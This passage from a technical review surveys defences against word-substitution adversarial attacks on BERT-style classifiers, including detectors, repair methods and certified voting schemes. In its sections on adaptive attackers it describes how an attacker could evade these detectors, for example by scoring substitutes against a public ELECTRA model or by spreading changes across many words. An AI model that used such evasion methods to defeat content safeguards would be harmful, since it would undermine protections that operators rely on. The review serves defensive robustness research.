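where v is the velocity of the flow, and its divergence, div v, measures how much the flow spreads points apart along the way. Spreading lowers the density. The system also learns its own measure of distance, which varies from place to place, because different regions of the embedding space have different shapes.

If log p(z) is above a threshold, the embedding goes to the classifier unchanged. Otherwise the system searches for the shortest path back to the manifold under the learned distance measure and classifies the point where the path ends. Since most normal texts pass through unchanged, accuracy on clean text should barely drop.

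Dang and Ma attacked BERT with and without this protection. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | TextFooler, undefended | TextFooler, defended | BERT-Attack, undefended | BERT-Attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 6.1 | 52.6 | 3.8 | 40.1 |
| AG News | 94.7 | 95.1 | 14.7 | 53.8 | 4.1 | 45.3 |
| Yelp | 95.2 | 95.3 | 5.2 | 54.0 | 5.4 | 48.5 |

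The strongest rival in the comparison, which projects features onto a learned "clean" subspace, reached 46.3% to 49.3% under TextFooler and lost 0.9 to 1.7 points of clean accuracy. Successful attacks also took more queries. On AG News, TextFooler needed 561 on average, up from 306.

The system is trained to fit the density of normal texts, preserve the overall shape of the data, and make the classifier's output for a repaired adversarial text match its output for the original. Only the third goal uses attacked texts. Without that goal, robust accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 48.6%, compared with 53.8% for the full system, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on training on attacked texts. Dropping either of the other two goals reduced robust accuracy to about 33%.

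Even with the full system, nearly half of the texts were still given a wrong label, and the attacks were standard ones that don't account for the density score. The repair step acts only on embeddings that look unlikely, so an attacker who keeps altering a text past the classifier's decision boundary, as in the test by Yoo and colleagues, could produce texts that look likely enough to reach the classifier unrepaired.

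## Detectors that look for the substituted word

Another family of detectors looks for the altered words themselves, whereas features of the whole text can show only that something is wrong with it. Most of these detectors then hide or replace the suspicious words and query the victim classifier again to see whether the label changes. The label of a normal film review usually depends on many words, so removing a few changes little. If a review is no longer classified as "positive" once two odd words are removed, someone has probably tampered with it.

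### Marking altered words and restoring them

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, built a detector called DISP from two copies of BERT. The first copy, the discriminator, produces a vector Tᵢ for each token (a word or a fragment of one) that depends on the surrounding words. A linear classifier then decides whether the token is untouched (c = 0) or altered (c = 1):

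rᵢ = argmax_c (w_c · Tᵢ + b_c)

The weights w_c and constants b_c come from training.

The second copy repairs the marked tokens. It hides each one and uses the two tokens on either side to predict a word embedding of 300 numbers. DISP then replaces the marked token with the real word whose embedding is nearest. Zhou and colleagues predicted an embedding instead of an exact word because a word of similar meaning should be enough for the classifier to get the label right.

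Zhou and colleagues trained DISP's discriminator on texts they had altered by inserting, deleting and swapping letters, replacing words at random, and replacing words with one of their ten nearest neighbours in a table of embeddings. To test DISP, they made 50 altered versions of each text and kept one that changed BERT's label, or the one with the lowest confidence if none did. This attack is weak compared with TextFooler, and BERT still labelled 85.7% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly.

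On SST-2 phrases, the discriminator found inserted letters with an F1 of 0.93. Its F1 was only 0.51 for words replaced by a near neighbour, the case most like a real word-level attack, and 0.20 for the same replacements in the longer IMDB reviews. DISP still raised accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 93.5%, close to BERT's 94.3% with no attack. The discriminator missed about four in five of the replaced words, so DISP can't have done this mainly by restoring the originals. Perhaps such a small change leaves a long review so close to the decision boundary that almost any further rewording pushes it back across, but Zhou and colleagues don't test this.

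On SST-2, accuracy over all five kinds of damage rose from 63.5% to 80.8%, still well short of the 92.3% on clean text. When Zhou and colleagues restored the original of every token that the discriminator had marked, accuracy reached 84.3%. Most of the remaining loss therefore came from altered words that the discriminator missed rather than from poor repairs.

DISP's repairs fail when the context gives no clue to the original word. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", nothing else indicates the reaction, and DISP replaced the misspelled word with "that". Running an ordinary spelling checker before DISP raised accuracy on SST-2 to 85.0%. On IMDB, the same combination scored 90.9%, compared with 93.1% for DISP alone, because the checker changed so many unusual but correct words. Fewer than one in twenty of the words it flagged on IMDB were damaged.

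### Replacing rare words with common ones

Maximilian Mozes and three colleagues took a much simpler approach in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. They found that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. The words that PWWS replaced in IMDB reviews typically occurred about 1,000 times in the classifier's training data, and their substitutes about 80 times. The gap was wider, roughly 2,000 against 30, when Mozes and colleagues swapped random words for random synonyms. So the pattern arises because common words have few synonyms as common as themselves, not because of how the attack chooses substitutes.

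Let φ(w) be the logarithm of a word's frequency in the training data. The method has three steps.

1. Select every word in the text X with φ(w) below a threshold δ.
2. For each selected word, gather its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings, and substitute the most frequent of these if it is more common than the original. Call the result X′.
3. Let y be the label that the classifier gives X, and f(X)_y its probability. Flag the text if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

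Mozes and colleagues set γ so that the method flagged at most 10% of normal validation texts, and they chose δ by trying several values against a simple synonym attack. The method needs no neural network apart from the victim classifier.

One of their examples starts with "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labels positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changes this to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the label becomes negative with 56.3% confidence. The frequency method replaces "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which happens to restore the original exactly, and the probability of "negative" falls from 0.563 to 0.001. Given the same text, DISP misses "odoriferous" but changes "a impertinent" to "the little", which is enough to restore the positive label.

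At a false-alarm rate of about 9%, the frequency method detected 76.4% of the IMDB reviews that PWWS had altered to attack RoBERTa, and DISP detected 66.2%. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) later compared the two methods on fixed examples from five word-level attacks on BERT. On IMDB, average accuracy was 14.6% without a defence, 66.6% after DISP's repairs and 82.0% after the frequency method's.

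The frequency method works best when the attacker takes substitutes from a thesaurus, as PWWS does. BAE, like BERT-Attack, takes them from a masked language model, and they are usually common words. On AG News, IMDB and Yelp, Zhu and colleagues measured the method's AUC at about 91% against PWWS and between 70.3% and 71.6% against BAE.

Rarity is still useful for detecting misspellings, including in text given to large language models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines a rarity test with the number of fragments the model splits a word into and the word's improbability under a small reference model. A majority vote of the three signals detects corrupted words with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81. Replacing each flagged word with the most frequent dictionary word within two letter edits restores 67.0% of the corrupted ones. The detector also has a false-repair rate of 22%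 to 25%, so rewriting every flagged word would damage a lot of correct text.

### Removing words one at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, made no assumption about word frequency and measured what each word does to the classifier's output. Their measure, word-level differential reaction (WDR), uses logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Let y* be the label that the classifier gives the full text, and let x∖xᵢ be the text with an "unknown" marker in place of word xᵢ. Then

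WDR(xᵢ) = f(x∖xᵢ)_{y*} − max_{y≠y*} f(x∖xᵢ)_y

This is the score of the originally predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes, computed with the word removed. A negative value means that removing that one word changes the predicted label.

One IMDB review begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen", and the classifier correctly labels it negative. With "worst" removed, the logit for "negative" is still 3.43 higher than the one for "positive". An attack then changes "worst" to "tough" and, later in the review, "sick" to "silly", which makes the label positive with a lead of 4.02. Removing "tough" lowers the logit for "positive" to −1.50 and raises the one for "negative" to 2.14, so the WDR is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64. Removing "silly" gives a WDR of −2.75. Removing a word the attack didn't change, such as "absolutely", leaves the wrong label in place, with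 a lead of 0.79.

The detector sorts the words' WDR values, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length and gives it to XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees. Because the list contains no words or class names, the same detector can work on a different dataset or classifier. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 IMDB reviews, half of them altered by PWWS, then tested it in other settings without retraining.

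WDR caught 96.3% of the IMDB reviews altered by BAE, while the frequency method caught 50.2%. WDR's F1 of 88.0% implies that it also flagged about a fifth of the normal reviews, so the frequency method might have come closer with a looser threshold. But when Zhu and colleagues held both methods to a 10% false-alarm rate on AG News, WDR still caught 91.4% of the BAE texts and the frequency method caught 65.0%.

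Short texts are harder for the detector. On the one-sentence reviews of MR, it caught 85.1% of the texts altered by PWWS, but its F1 of 74.1% implies that it also flagged more than a third of the normal ones. In a short sentence, one word often determines the label by itself, even when the text has not been attacked.

WDR is also expensive. It runs the victim classifier once for every word, which means over 200 extra runs for an average IMDB review.

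Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, mask each of the n words in turn, fill the gap with each of a masked language model's k best guesses, and classify all n × k resulting texts. The score is the share of those texts whose label differs from the original prediction. The guesses should mostly preserve a normal text's label, but in an adversarial text they often restore the label it had before the attack, because they replace the attacker's unusual word with a more ordinary one. This takes even more classifier runs than WDR, so a second version uses gradients to skip words that matter little to the prediction, which requires full access to the victim classifier.

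### Measuring how far the embedding moves

Changes in the output can be a blunt measure, especially when a classifier is very confident. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure changes inside the network instead. They first give each word an importance score. The version that worked best uses gradients:

αₖ = Σⱼ ‖∇_{eⱼ} ℓ‖

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss for the label it predicted, and the sum runs over the embeddings eⱼ of the fragments of word k. A large αₖ means that a slight shift in the word's embedding would strongly affect the prediction.

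GPS then masks the 20 most important words, one at a time. Let e be the average of the network's final-layer vectors for the full text, and ẽₖ the same average with word k masked. The sensitivity of the word is

sₖ = 1 − (e · ẽₖ) / (‖e‖ ‖ẽₖ‖)

which is 0 if the embedding keeps its direction and grows as it turns away. Tuck and Verma illustrate this with "The film was severely awful", in which an attacker has changed "awful" to "terrible". Masking "terrible" gives 0.028. Masking "awful" in the original gives 0.014.

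In the last step, a small recurrent network of about 257,000 parameters takes the sensitivities and importance scores in word order and classifies the text as adversarial or clean. It is trained on labelled examples of both.

Tuck and Verma found that masking a word moved the embedding 1.93 times as far in adversarial texts as in normal ones, averaged over three datasets, three attacks and two victim classifiers (RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a newer related model). The ratio was almost as high, 1.88, when they masked words at random, so the whole adversarial text seems to be unstable, not just the altered words. In about one experiment in nine, adversarial texts were no more sensitive to masking than normal ones.

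Choosing words by gradient rather than at random still raised detection accuracy from 77.4% to 89.9% on Yelp reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool RoBERTa. Some of that gain may come from the importance scores rather than the choice of words, because the random version gives all its chosen words the same score, which provides the recurrent network with less information.

GPS with gradients averaged about 88% accuracy over the 18 combinations. BERT-Attack was the hardest to detect, with accuracies between 75.5% and 87.0%. Another detector, which measures how steeply the classifier's loss rises around a text, did better against that attack on IMDB and Yelp. GPS was strongest on DeepWordBug's misspellings, at 89.5% to 96.8%. In that comparison, it usually did better than *TextShield* (2023), which trains a detector on importance scores alone and adds a corrector for the texts it flags.

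A GPS detector trained on misspellings doesn't transfer well to word substitutions. When trained on DeepWordBug texts, it had an F1 of 0.94 on that attack but 0.65 on BERT-Attack, about the same as flagging every text in a balanced test. A detector trained on BERT-Attack had an F1 of 0.86 on DeepWordBug.

Tuck and Verma also examined whether detection depends on finding the altered words. They ranked their experiments by how high the importance scores placed the altered words, and again by detection accuracy. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, but no correlation for DeepWordBug. DeepWordBug misspells words, which breaks them into fragments and may disturb the embedding in ways that show up whichever words the detector masks.

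Masking 20 words is more than GPS needs, since masking five gave over 98% of the F1 that masking 50 gave. But GPS still needs the classifier's gradients, which a company that rents a classifier over the internet usually can't get.

### A model already trained to spot replaced words

RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, needs neither the gradients nor the training. It uses an existing language model, ELECTRA, for a task close to the one it was trained on. ELECTRA learned English from texts in which a smaller network had hidden about 15% of the words and filled the gaps with plausible guesses. For every position, ELECTRA had to tell whether the word was original. A word-level attack makes the same kind of change, but the attacker chooses the words to fool a classifier.

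RTD-Guard uses the largest public version of ELECTRA, which has 335 million parameters, without modification. For a text x with predicted label c, RTD-Guard works as follows.

1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability pᵢ that it is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest pᵢ, which gives a new text xᵐ.
3. The victim classifier processes both x and xᵐ, and the score is S = (f(x)_c − f(xᵐ)_c)².
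4. If S exceeds 0.09, RTD-Guard flags the text.

Since 0.09 = 0.3², the last step asks whether the classifier's confidence in its original answer has shifted by more than 0.3.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate RTD-Guard with an AG News item about Leontien Zijlaard-van Moorsel, a Dutch cyclist who won an Olympic gold medal in Athens. The classifier labels the original Sports with 0.99 confidence. The attack changes 11 words, so that she wins "the gold decorating" in the "routing bicycles capita time experiments" at the "Olimpia Clinics", and the label becomes Sci/Tech with 0.63 confidence. RTD-Guard masks "females", "capita", "experiments", "Clinics" and part of "Domingos" (the attack's substitute for "Wednesday"). The classifier then labels the text Sports with 0.98 confidence.

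The four categories' probabilities add up to 1, so Sci/Tech can have kept at most 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. The score is therefore at least

S ≥ (0.63 − 0.02)² = 0.61² ≈ 0.37

which is about four times the threshold. Six altered words, including "decorating" and "routing", were still in the text. RTD-Guard doesn't have to find every substitution, only enough of them to undo their combined effect.

The fixed threshold has a limit that this example doesn't reach. Confidence in the wrong label can't fall by more than its starting value, so if that confidence starts below 0.3, its fall can never produce a score above 0.09. This can't happen with two categories, because the winning label always has a confidence of at least 0.5. With ten or more, an attacker could sometimes succeed with less than 0.3, and the defender would need a lower threshold.

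Zhu and colleagues ran RTD-Guard and several other detectors on the same attacked texts as robust density estimation. The table gives the results for AG News. Each pair gives the AUC, then the share of adversarial texts caught at 10% false alarms, both in percent. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the language model GPT-2. GradMask masks the word with the largest gradient and tracks the classifier's confidence. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on grammar and similarity. The runtimes are for 2,444 texts from the TextFooler test.

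| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 88.6 / 69.5 | 86.9 / 66.2 | 66.3 / 23.0 | 65.9 / 31.4 | 123.1 s |
| Frequency-guided substitution | 84.2 / 82.4 | 91.0 / 91.0 | 71.6 / 65.0 | 72.9 / 64.1 | 78.3 s |
| Word-level differential reaction | 97.2 / 96.5 | 96.9 / 94.2 | 95.8 / 91.4 | 96.3 / 94.1 | 384.1 s |
| GradMask | 96.4 / 95.4 | 95.6 / 90.9 | 94.5 / 90.6 | 93.7 / 99.0 | 168.3 s |
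| RTD-Guard | 98.4 / 97.5 | 98.3 / 98.1 | 97.8 / 98.1 | 97.5 / 100 | 35.3 s |

RTD-Guard also had the highest AUC in seven of the eight tests on IMDB and Yelp. The exception was TF-adj on IMDB, where robust density estimation reached 98.0% and RTD-Guard 96.5%. On AG News, RTD-Guard's AUC is only one or two points higher than WDR's, but it takes less than a tenth of the time and needs no adversarial texts for training. Running the victim classifier twice takes up about half of its 35.3 seconds. With a version of ELECTRA that has only 14 million parameters, RTD-Guard still had an AUC of 97.7% against TextFooler and 95.2% against BAE.

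RTD-Guard detects attacks about equally well however it disables the suspicious words. Zhu and colleagues tried deleting them, replacing them with an "unknown" marker and filling the gaps with words predicted by a language model, and every AUC on AG News was between 96.3% and 98.0%.

RTD-Guard needs an ELECTRA-style model for the language of the text, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it may fail on multilingual input.

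### Why masking important words harms clean texts

In most tests, GradMask did best when it masked only one word, while RTD-Guard masks five. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of masked words for both, GradMask's F1 fell, mainly because it flagged more and more clean texts. RTD-Guard's F1 stayed level or improved.

The reason is that a gradient picks out the words on which the current prediction depends. In an adversarial text, those are often the attacker's substitutes, which the detector should mask, but in a clean text they are the words that carry the meaning. In "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", masking "smart" leaves two compliments, so the review is still clearly positive. Masking "sweet" and "playful" as well removes all the praise, so the classifier's confidence is likely to fall. The score then jumps as it would for an adversarial text.

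A detector that masks only one word avoids much of this damage, but it may miss an attack that spreads its effect over several substitutions. In the cycling item, which has eleven altered words, masking one may not restore the right label. WDR and GPS mask many words, one at a time, which protects the meaning of a clean text but requires many more runs.

ELECTRA ranks words by how badly they fit their context, which has little to do with how much they matter to the label. According to Zhu and colleagues, the worst-fitting words in clean texts are mostly names, rare terms and connecting words, so masking five of them usually preserves the main meaning. This may be truer of reviews than of news, where a name can reveal the topic, but RTD-Guard's results on AG News show no obvious harm.

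Another disadvantage of gradients is that they may rank words differently than the attacker did. The attacker chose words by their importance for the correct label, but the defender sees only the wrong label and has to compute importance for that one.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The main experiments on DISP, WDR, GPS and RTD-Guard all use attackers that don't know about the detector. Mosca and colleagues call testing against adaptive attacks a priority for future work and expect that detectors like theirs could lead to attacks that don't depend on a few decisive words. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker queries only the victim classifier.

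In a preliminary test, Mozes and colleagues allowed the attacks to use only substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced, which should prevent the frequency method from detecting them. The attacks became much weaker because they had fewer candidates to choose from. But an attacker doesn't need to match frequencies exactly, and can instead use any words above the threshold δ, or rare words whose common synonyms don't restore the label.

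Wang, Xiong and He ran the more demanding test, a live attack in which the attacker queries the classifier and the frequency method together. Their victim was a convolutional network, an older kind of classifier, trained on AG News. The frequency method raised accuracy under PWWS from 37.1% to 75.8% on fixed examples, but accuracy was only 45.4% under live attack. Over five attacks, accuracy with the method was between 76% and 80% on fixed examples and between 43% and 51% under live attack. Wang, Xiong and He suggest that the attacks switched to high-frequency words. They left DISP out of this test because running its extra networks for every query would have taken too long.

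RTD-Guard might hold up better, since it catches 98% of the texts produced by BAE, which already chooses words that suit their context. But anyone can download the same ELECTRA model, so an attacker could score every candidate word without sending any queries and discard those it flags. An attacker could also spread the attack over many words, so that masking five of them doesn't restore the correct label.

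Attackers can also push a text further past the decision boundary, which makes the wrong label harder to undo. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on texts whose wrong label had a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 for one dataset). Robust density estimation had an F1 between 31% and 48% on SST-2 and Yelp. At 10% false alarms, those scores mean that it caught roughly 20% to 35% of the adversarial texts, while a random detector would have caught 10%. The result is poor, but Yin and colleagues are too harsh in calling it worse than random guessing. The stronger attack reduced text quality only slightly. When human raters scored how well the SST-2 texts kept their meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave ordinary adversarial texts 3.96 and high-confidence ones 3.90.

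Detectors that mask words may be less affected by this. Yin and colleagues' detector masks random words in up to 100 copies of the text, measures the average loss of confidence, and combines this with how much the prediction varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. It kept more than 90% of its performance on the high-confidence texts. RTD-Guard masks only five words and makes a single comparison. Its design relies on adversarial texts lying just past the decision boundary, and Zhu and colleagues did not test it on texts that lie further away.

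## Random synonym substitution with a vote over many copies

An adversarial text usually depends on a particular combination of altered words. A defender can try to break up that combination by changing words at random, without working out which ones the attacker altered. One random change may miss the important words or damage the text, so most defences of this kind make many altered copies of each text, classify them all and combine the answers.

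*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced a forerunner that classifies only one rewritten copy of each text. Each time a text is used in training, the method picks a replacement rate between a set minimum and maximum, chooses that share of the words at random and swaps each for a random synonym. The classifier therefore learns from a different version of the text, with the same label, in each pass through the training data. After training, the system rewrites each incoming text in the same way before classifying it.

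Wang and Wang let PWWS attack the defended classifiers directly. On IMDB, the defence raised a convolutional network's accuracy under attack from 13.5% to 81.2%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. On Yahoo! Answers, where the classifier sorts questions into ten topics, accuracy under attack rose from 28.8% to 62.6%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. All the classifiers used older kinds of network than BERT. The tests don't separate the benefit of training on synonyms from that of confusing the attacker with random rewrites. With only one rewritten copy, a text near the decision boundary may get a different label each time it is submitted.

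### A vote with a guarantee

Voting over many copies makes the label stable enough to prove guarantees about it. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) shows how to prove that no combination of listed synonyms can change the winning label for a particular text. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. A system's certified accuracy is the share of test texts that it both labels correctly and certifies.

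SAFER uses two sets of words for every word x. The synonym set S_x contains x and the substitutes available to the attacker, which Ye and colleagues define as all words with an embedding similarity to x of at least 0.8. The perturbation set P_x contains the substitutes that the defender uses. To build it, SAFER collects the synonyms of x, then their synonyms, and so on until it finds no new words, and keeps up to 100 of the words most similar to x.

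To make a random copy Z of a text X, SAFER replaces each word with a random member of its perturbation set, all members being equally likely. Let f be the underlying classifier, which Ye and colleagues train on texts altered in this way. Then

g(X, c) = P(f(Z) = c)

is the share of all possible copies of X that f labels c. The "smoothed" classifier returns the label with the largest share.

Suppose an attacker now turns X into X′. The defender's copies will come from different perturbation sets, but the sets of a word and its synonym overlap, so many copies of X are also possible copies of X′. The classifier gives those shared copies the same label in both cases, and only the others can shift the vote. The smallest overlap for a word x is

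q_x = min over x′ in S_x of |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|

where the vertical bars count the words in a set. If the attacker may replace up to R words, SAFER multiplies the R smallest overlaps in the text and subtracts the product from 1:

q_X = 1 − q₍₁₎ × q₍₂₎ × … × q₍R₎

The product is the share of copies that the original has in common with the least similar text the attacker can build. Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that a word and its synonyms always have perturbation sets of the same size. It then states that

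|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q_X

for every label c and every X′ within the attacker's reach. In the worst case, all the copies that X doesn't share with X′ voted for c, and none of the copies that take their place do.

The attacker can therefore take at most q_X from the correct label y and add at most q_X to the strongest other label, y_B. The correct label is certain to win if

g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) > 2q_X

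Ye and colleagues also prove that nobody can derive a tighter bound from the two vote shares alone.

### An example with two replaceable words

Take the phrase "a smart and playful comedy", which a classifier has to label positive or negative, and suppose that only "smart" and "playful" have synonyms. Each has a perturbation set of 100 words. The least similar synonym of "smart" shares 95 of its 100 words, and the least similar synonym of "playful" shares 90. (These numbers are invented for the example.) If the attacker may replace both words,

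q_X = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145

so the winning label needs a lead of more than 0.29.

If 90% of the copies come out positive and 10% negative, the lead is 0.80 and SAFER certifies the text, because even the worst attack would leave the vote at 75.5% to 24.5%. If the vote is 60% to 40%, the lead is only 0.20 and SAFER doesn't certify the text, because it can't rule out an attack that turns the vote into 45.5% to 54.5%, though such an attack may not exist.

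This phrase has just 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible copies, but a full review has far too many to classify. SAFER samples n = 5,000 copies and subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the lead:

2√[(log(1/δ) + log|Y|) / 2n]

where |Y| is the number of labels and δ is the accepted risk of a false certificate, set at 1%. For two labels the allowance is 0.046. A sampled vote of 66% to 34% would therefore also fail in this example, since its lead of 0.32 clears the required 0.29 by only 0.03.

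In a long text, even high overlaps multiply to a small number. With fifty replaceable words and an overlap of 95% each, the original and altered texts would share only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of their copies, too few for any vote to certify the prediction. SAFER can still certify long reviews because every word in a family of up to 100 linked synonyms gets the same perturbation set, which makes the overlap complete.

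Raising the limit above 100 makes more of the sets identical but also allows substitutes further from the original meaning. Ye and colleagues tried several limits with a convolutional network on IMDB. At 20 words, clean accuracy was 88.5% and certified accuracy was 65.6%. At 100 they were 88.1% and 81.2%, and at 1,000 they were 67.5% and 65.1%.

With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews. TextFooler had reduced the accuracy of an undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, the convolutional network had a certified accuracy of only 24.9%, though the best earlier method reached 14.0%.

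### Attackers who don't use the list

SAFER's certificate holds only if every substitute comes from a synonym list that the defender has. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from a language model, and DeepWordBug misspells words, so both can use unlisted words, and a single one voids the certificate. Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown word" marker to every synonym set, but they did not test this.

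*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, which needs no synonym list because it masks words instead of replacing them. A masked word looks the same to the classifier whatever the attacker wrote there. RanMASK keeps k of a text's h words, chosen at random, and masks the rest. It classifies many such copies with a network trained on masked texts and takes a majority vote.

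If the attacker alters d words, the share of copies in which at least one of them is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. All the other copies are identical for the original and the altered text. The attacker can also only take away votes that were correct to begin with, so Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor β. This is the probability that the classifier labels a copy of the original correctly, given that at least one of the attacked positions is visible. If p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies with the correct label, the text is certified when

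p − βΔ > 0.5

If RanMASK keeps four words of a 40-word news item and an attacker alters five, then C(35, 4) / C(40, 4) = 52,360 / 91,390 ≈ 0.573, and Δ ≈ 0.427. If β is 1, its maximum, p must exceed 0.927. Zeng and colleagues set β equal to p, which lowers the threshold to 0.873.

They justify this by showing that β and p are almost equal when the attacked positions are random. But a real attacker picks the words that matter most, and copies that show those words are more likely to get the right label, so β is larger than p. Certificates that depend on the lower requirement are therefore estimates rather than proofs.

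On that basis, RanMASK certified more than half of the AG News items against any change of five words. It hid 90% of each text, and clean accuracy was still 91.1%. On SST-2, it certified more than half of the items against any change of two words by hiding 70% of each text, but clean accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 92.4% when it hid 30%. Heavy masking usually hides the one or two words that decide a phrase's sentiment. Protecting a short phrase against any two-word change also seems odd, because some of those changes reverse the meaning and should change the label.

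### How a vote hides the attacker's progress

Zeng and colleagues also ran live attacks on RanMASK and SAFER, using 100 copies per text. They combined the classifier's outputs either by majority vote, which counts only the label predicted for each copy, or by summing the raw scores for each label across copies, so that even a small loss of confidence changes the total. The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, in percent.

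| Defence | Majority vote | Summed scores |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6 | 26.1 |
| RanMASK, hiding 5% of words | 68.6 | 13.2 |
| RanMASK, hiding 90% of words | 51.9 | 47.3 |

Without a defence, accuracy under attack was 5.6%. SAFER loses most of its apparent strength when the attacker can see the summed scores. Its copies nearly always agree, so replacing a single word often changes no votes. TextFooler then cannot rank the words or tell which substitute brought it closer to its goal. Hiding 5% of the words has much the same effect, even though it certifies texts against almost no altered words.

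An attack that changes several words at once, or uses only labels, would depend less on this feedback. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend the majority vote for real services but summed scores for research, where the aim is to measure the classifier's robustness. With summed scores, hiding 90% of the words is the best of the three settings, but it still loses about half of the texts.

### Using the vote as a detector

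A vote can also detect an attack. Wang, Xiong and He's Randomized Substitution and Vote makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% of the words in each with random synonyms (80% for IMDB), leaving the most common words alone. It then adds up the classifier's scores over the copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the classifier's label for the submitted text, the system flags the text as adversarial and returns the label from the vote.

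The idea came from a test on news items that TextFooler had altered. Hiding 40% of the words at random restored the correct label for about half of these items, while accuracy on unaltered items stayed above 90%. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better because it keeps more of the meaning.

The copies don't have to be good English for the vote to work. In one example, an attack on a news item about web browsers changed the classifier's label from Sci/Tech to World, with 54.2% confidence. None of the copies restored the original wording, and one contained the phrase "flaw that blue users at risk". The classifier's combined output for the copies was still 93.6% for Sci/Tech.

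On fixed examples from five attacks on BERT, the method raised average accuracy on IMDB to 88.7%, nearly seven points above the frequency method, without reducing clean accuracy. Under live attack, a convolutional network using the method on AG News had an accuracy between 81% and 89%, about the same as on fixed examples, whereas the frequency method lost most of its benefit.

This seems to conflict with the results for SAFER, since Randomized Substitution and Vote also sums scores. The number of copies may explain part of the difference. If 80% of all possible copies would get the right label, the share that does in a random sample of 25 has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 8 percentage points. With 100 copies, it is 4 points. Using more copies therefore makes the classifier's answer more consistent, which also gives the attacker more reliable feedback.

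The attacks in the experiments by Wang, Xiong and He also seem to have been weaker. TextFooler left an undefended BERT with 61.3% accuracy on AG News, compared with the 5.6% that Zeng and colleagues measured. The live test covered only one network and one dataset.

El Lel and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks*, dropped synonyms. Their first model makes nine copies of the text and replaces about a third of the words in each, apart from function words, with random words from the training data. On fixed examples from IMDB and Yelp, it labelled 83.7% of the adversarial texts correctly on average, compared with 75.7% for Randomized Substitution and Vote and 70.3% for the frequency method. El Lel and colleagues first targeted the most influential words, but the results improved as they made the choice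 more uniform. Unrelated words probably do little harm in a long review, which has plenty of other clues. They would do more damage in a one-sentence review, but El Lel and colleagues did not test reviews that short.

Their second model feeds the outputs of all three defences into a small classifier trained on normal and adversarial texts. The best version labelled 93.17% of the adversarial texts correctly, which was often better than the victim classifier's accuracy on the original texts. But the task has only two labels, so treating a text as adversarial means reversing its label, and a model that reverses labels readily will do well on adversarial texts. The average detection F1 was 86.2%, which with a recall of 93.17% implies a precision of about 80%. If half of the test texts were normal, the model treated more than a fifth of those as adversarial. El Lel and colleagues ran no live attacks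 and acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it.

### Attackers with their own copy of the system

Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, point out that a website would notice someone sending hundreds of nearly identical texts. So they assume that the attacker works on a private copy of the classifier and submits only the finished text.

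The Sample Shielding defence draws 100 random samples from each text, each containing 30% of its words, and takes a majority vote over the classifier's labels for the samples. It needs no synonyms and no retraining. If an attack depends on four altered words, all four appear together in fewer than 1% of the samples (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008).

In the first test, the attackers didn't know about the sampling. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 91.3% to 1%, and Sample Shielding brought it back to 74.4%. On AG News, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 18.7% to 75.5%. It lowered clean accuracy by about five points in both cases. Sampling whole sentences gave slightly higher accuracy on IMDB, 78.1%, but only 29.6% on AG News, where most items have too few sentences to sample from. Across three classifiers, three datasets and four attacks, attack success rates with word sampling were 13%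 to 36%.

Rusert and Srinivasan then let the attackers add Sample Shielding to their private copies. Surprisingly, the success rates fell further, to between 0% and 15%. Rusert and Srinivasan attribute this to the random samples, which give the attackers unreliable feedback.

Another of their results suggests a further reason. The same attacks seemed to work well on the attacker's private copy, where TextFooler brought BERT's accuracy on IMDB down to 18%, but accuracy was 80% when the website drew new samples from the finished texts. An attack stops as soon as one random draw produces the wrong label, so many of the finished texts had succeeded only by chance on a single draw.

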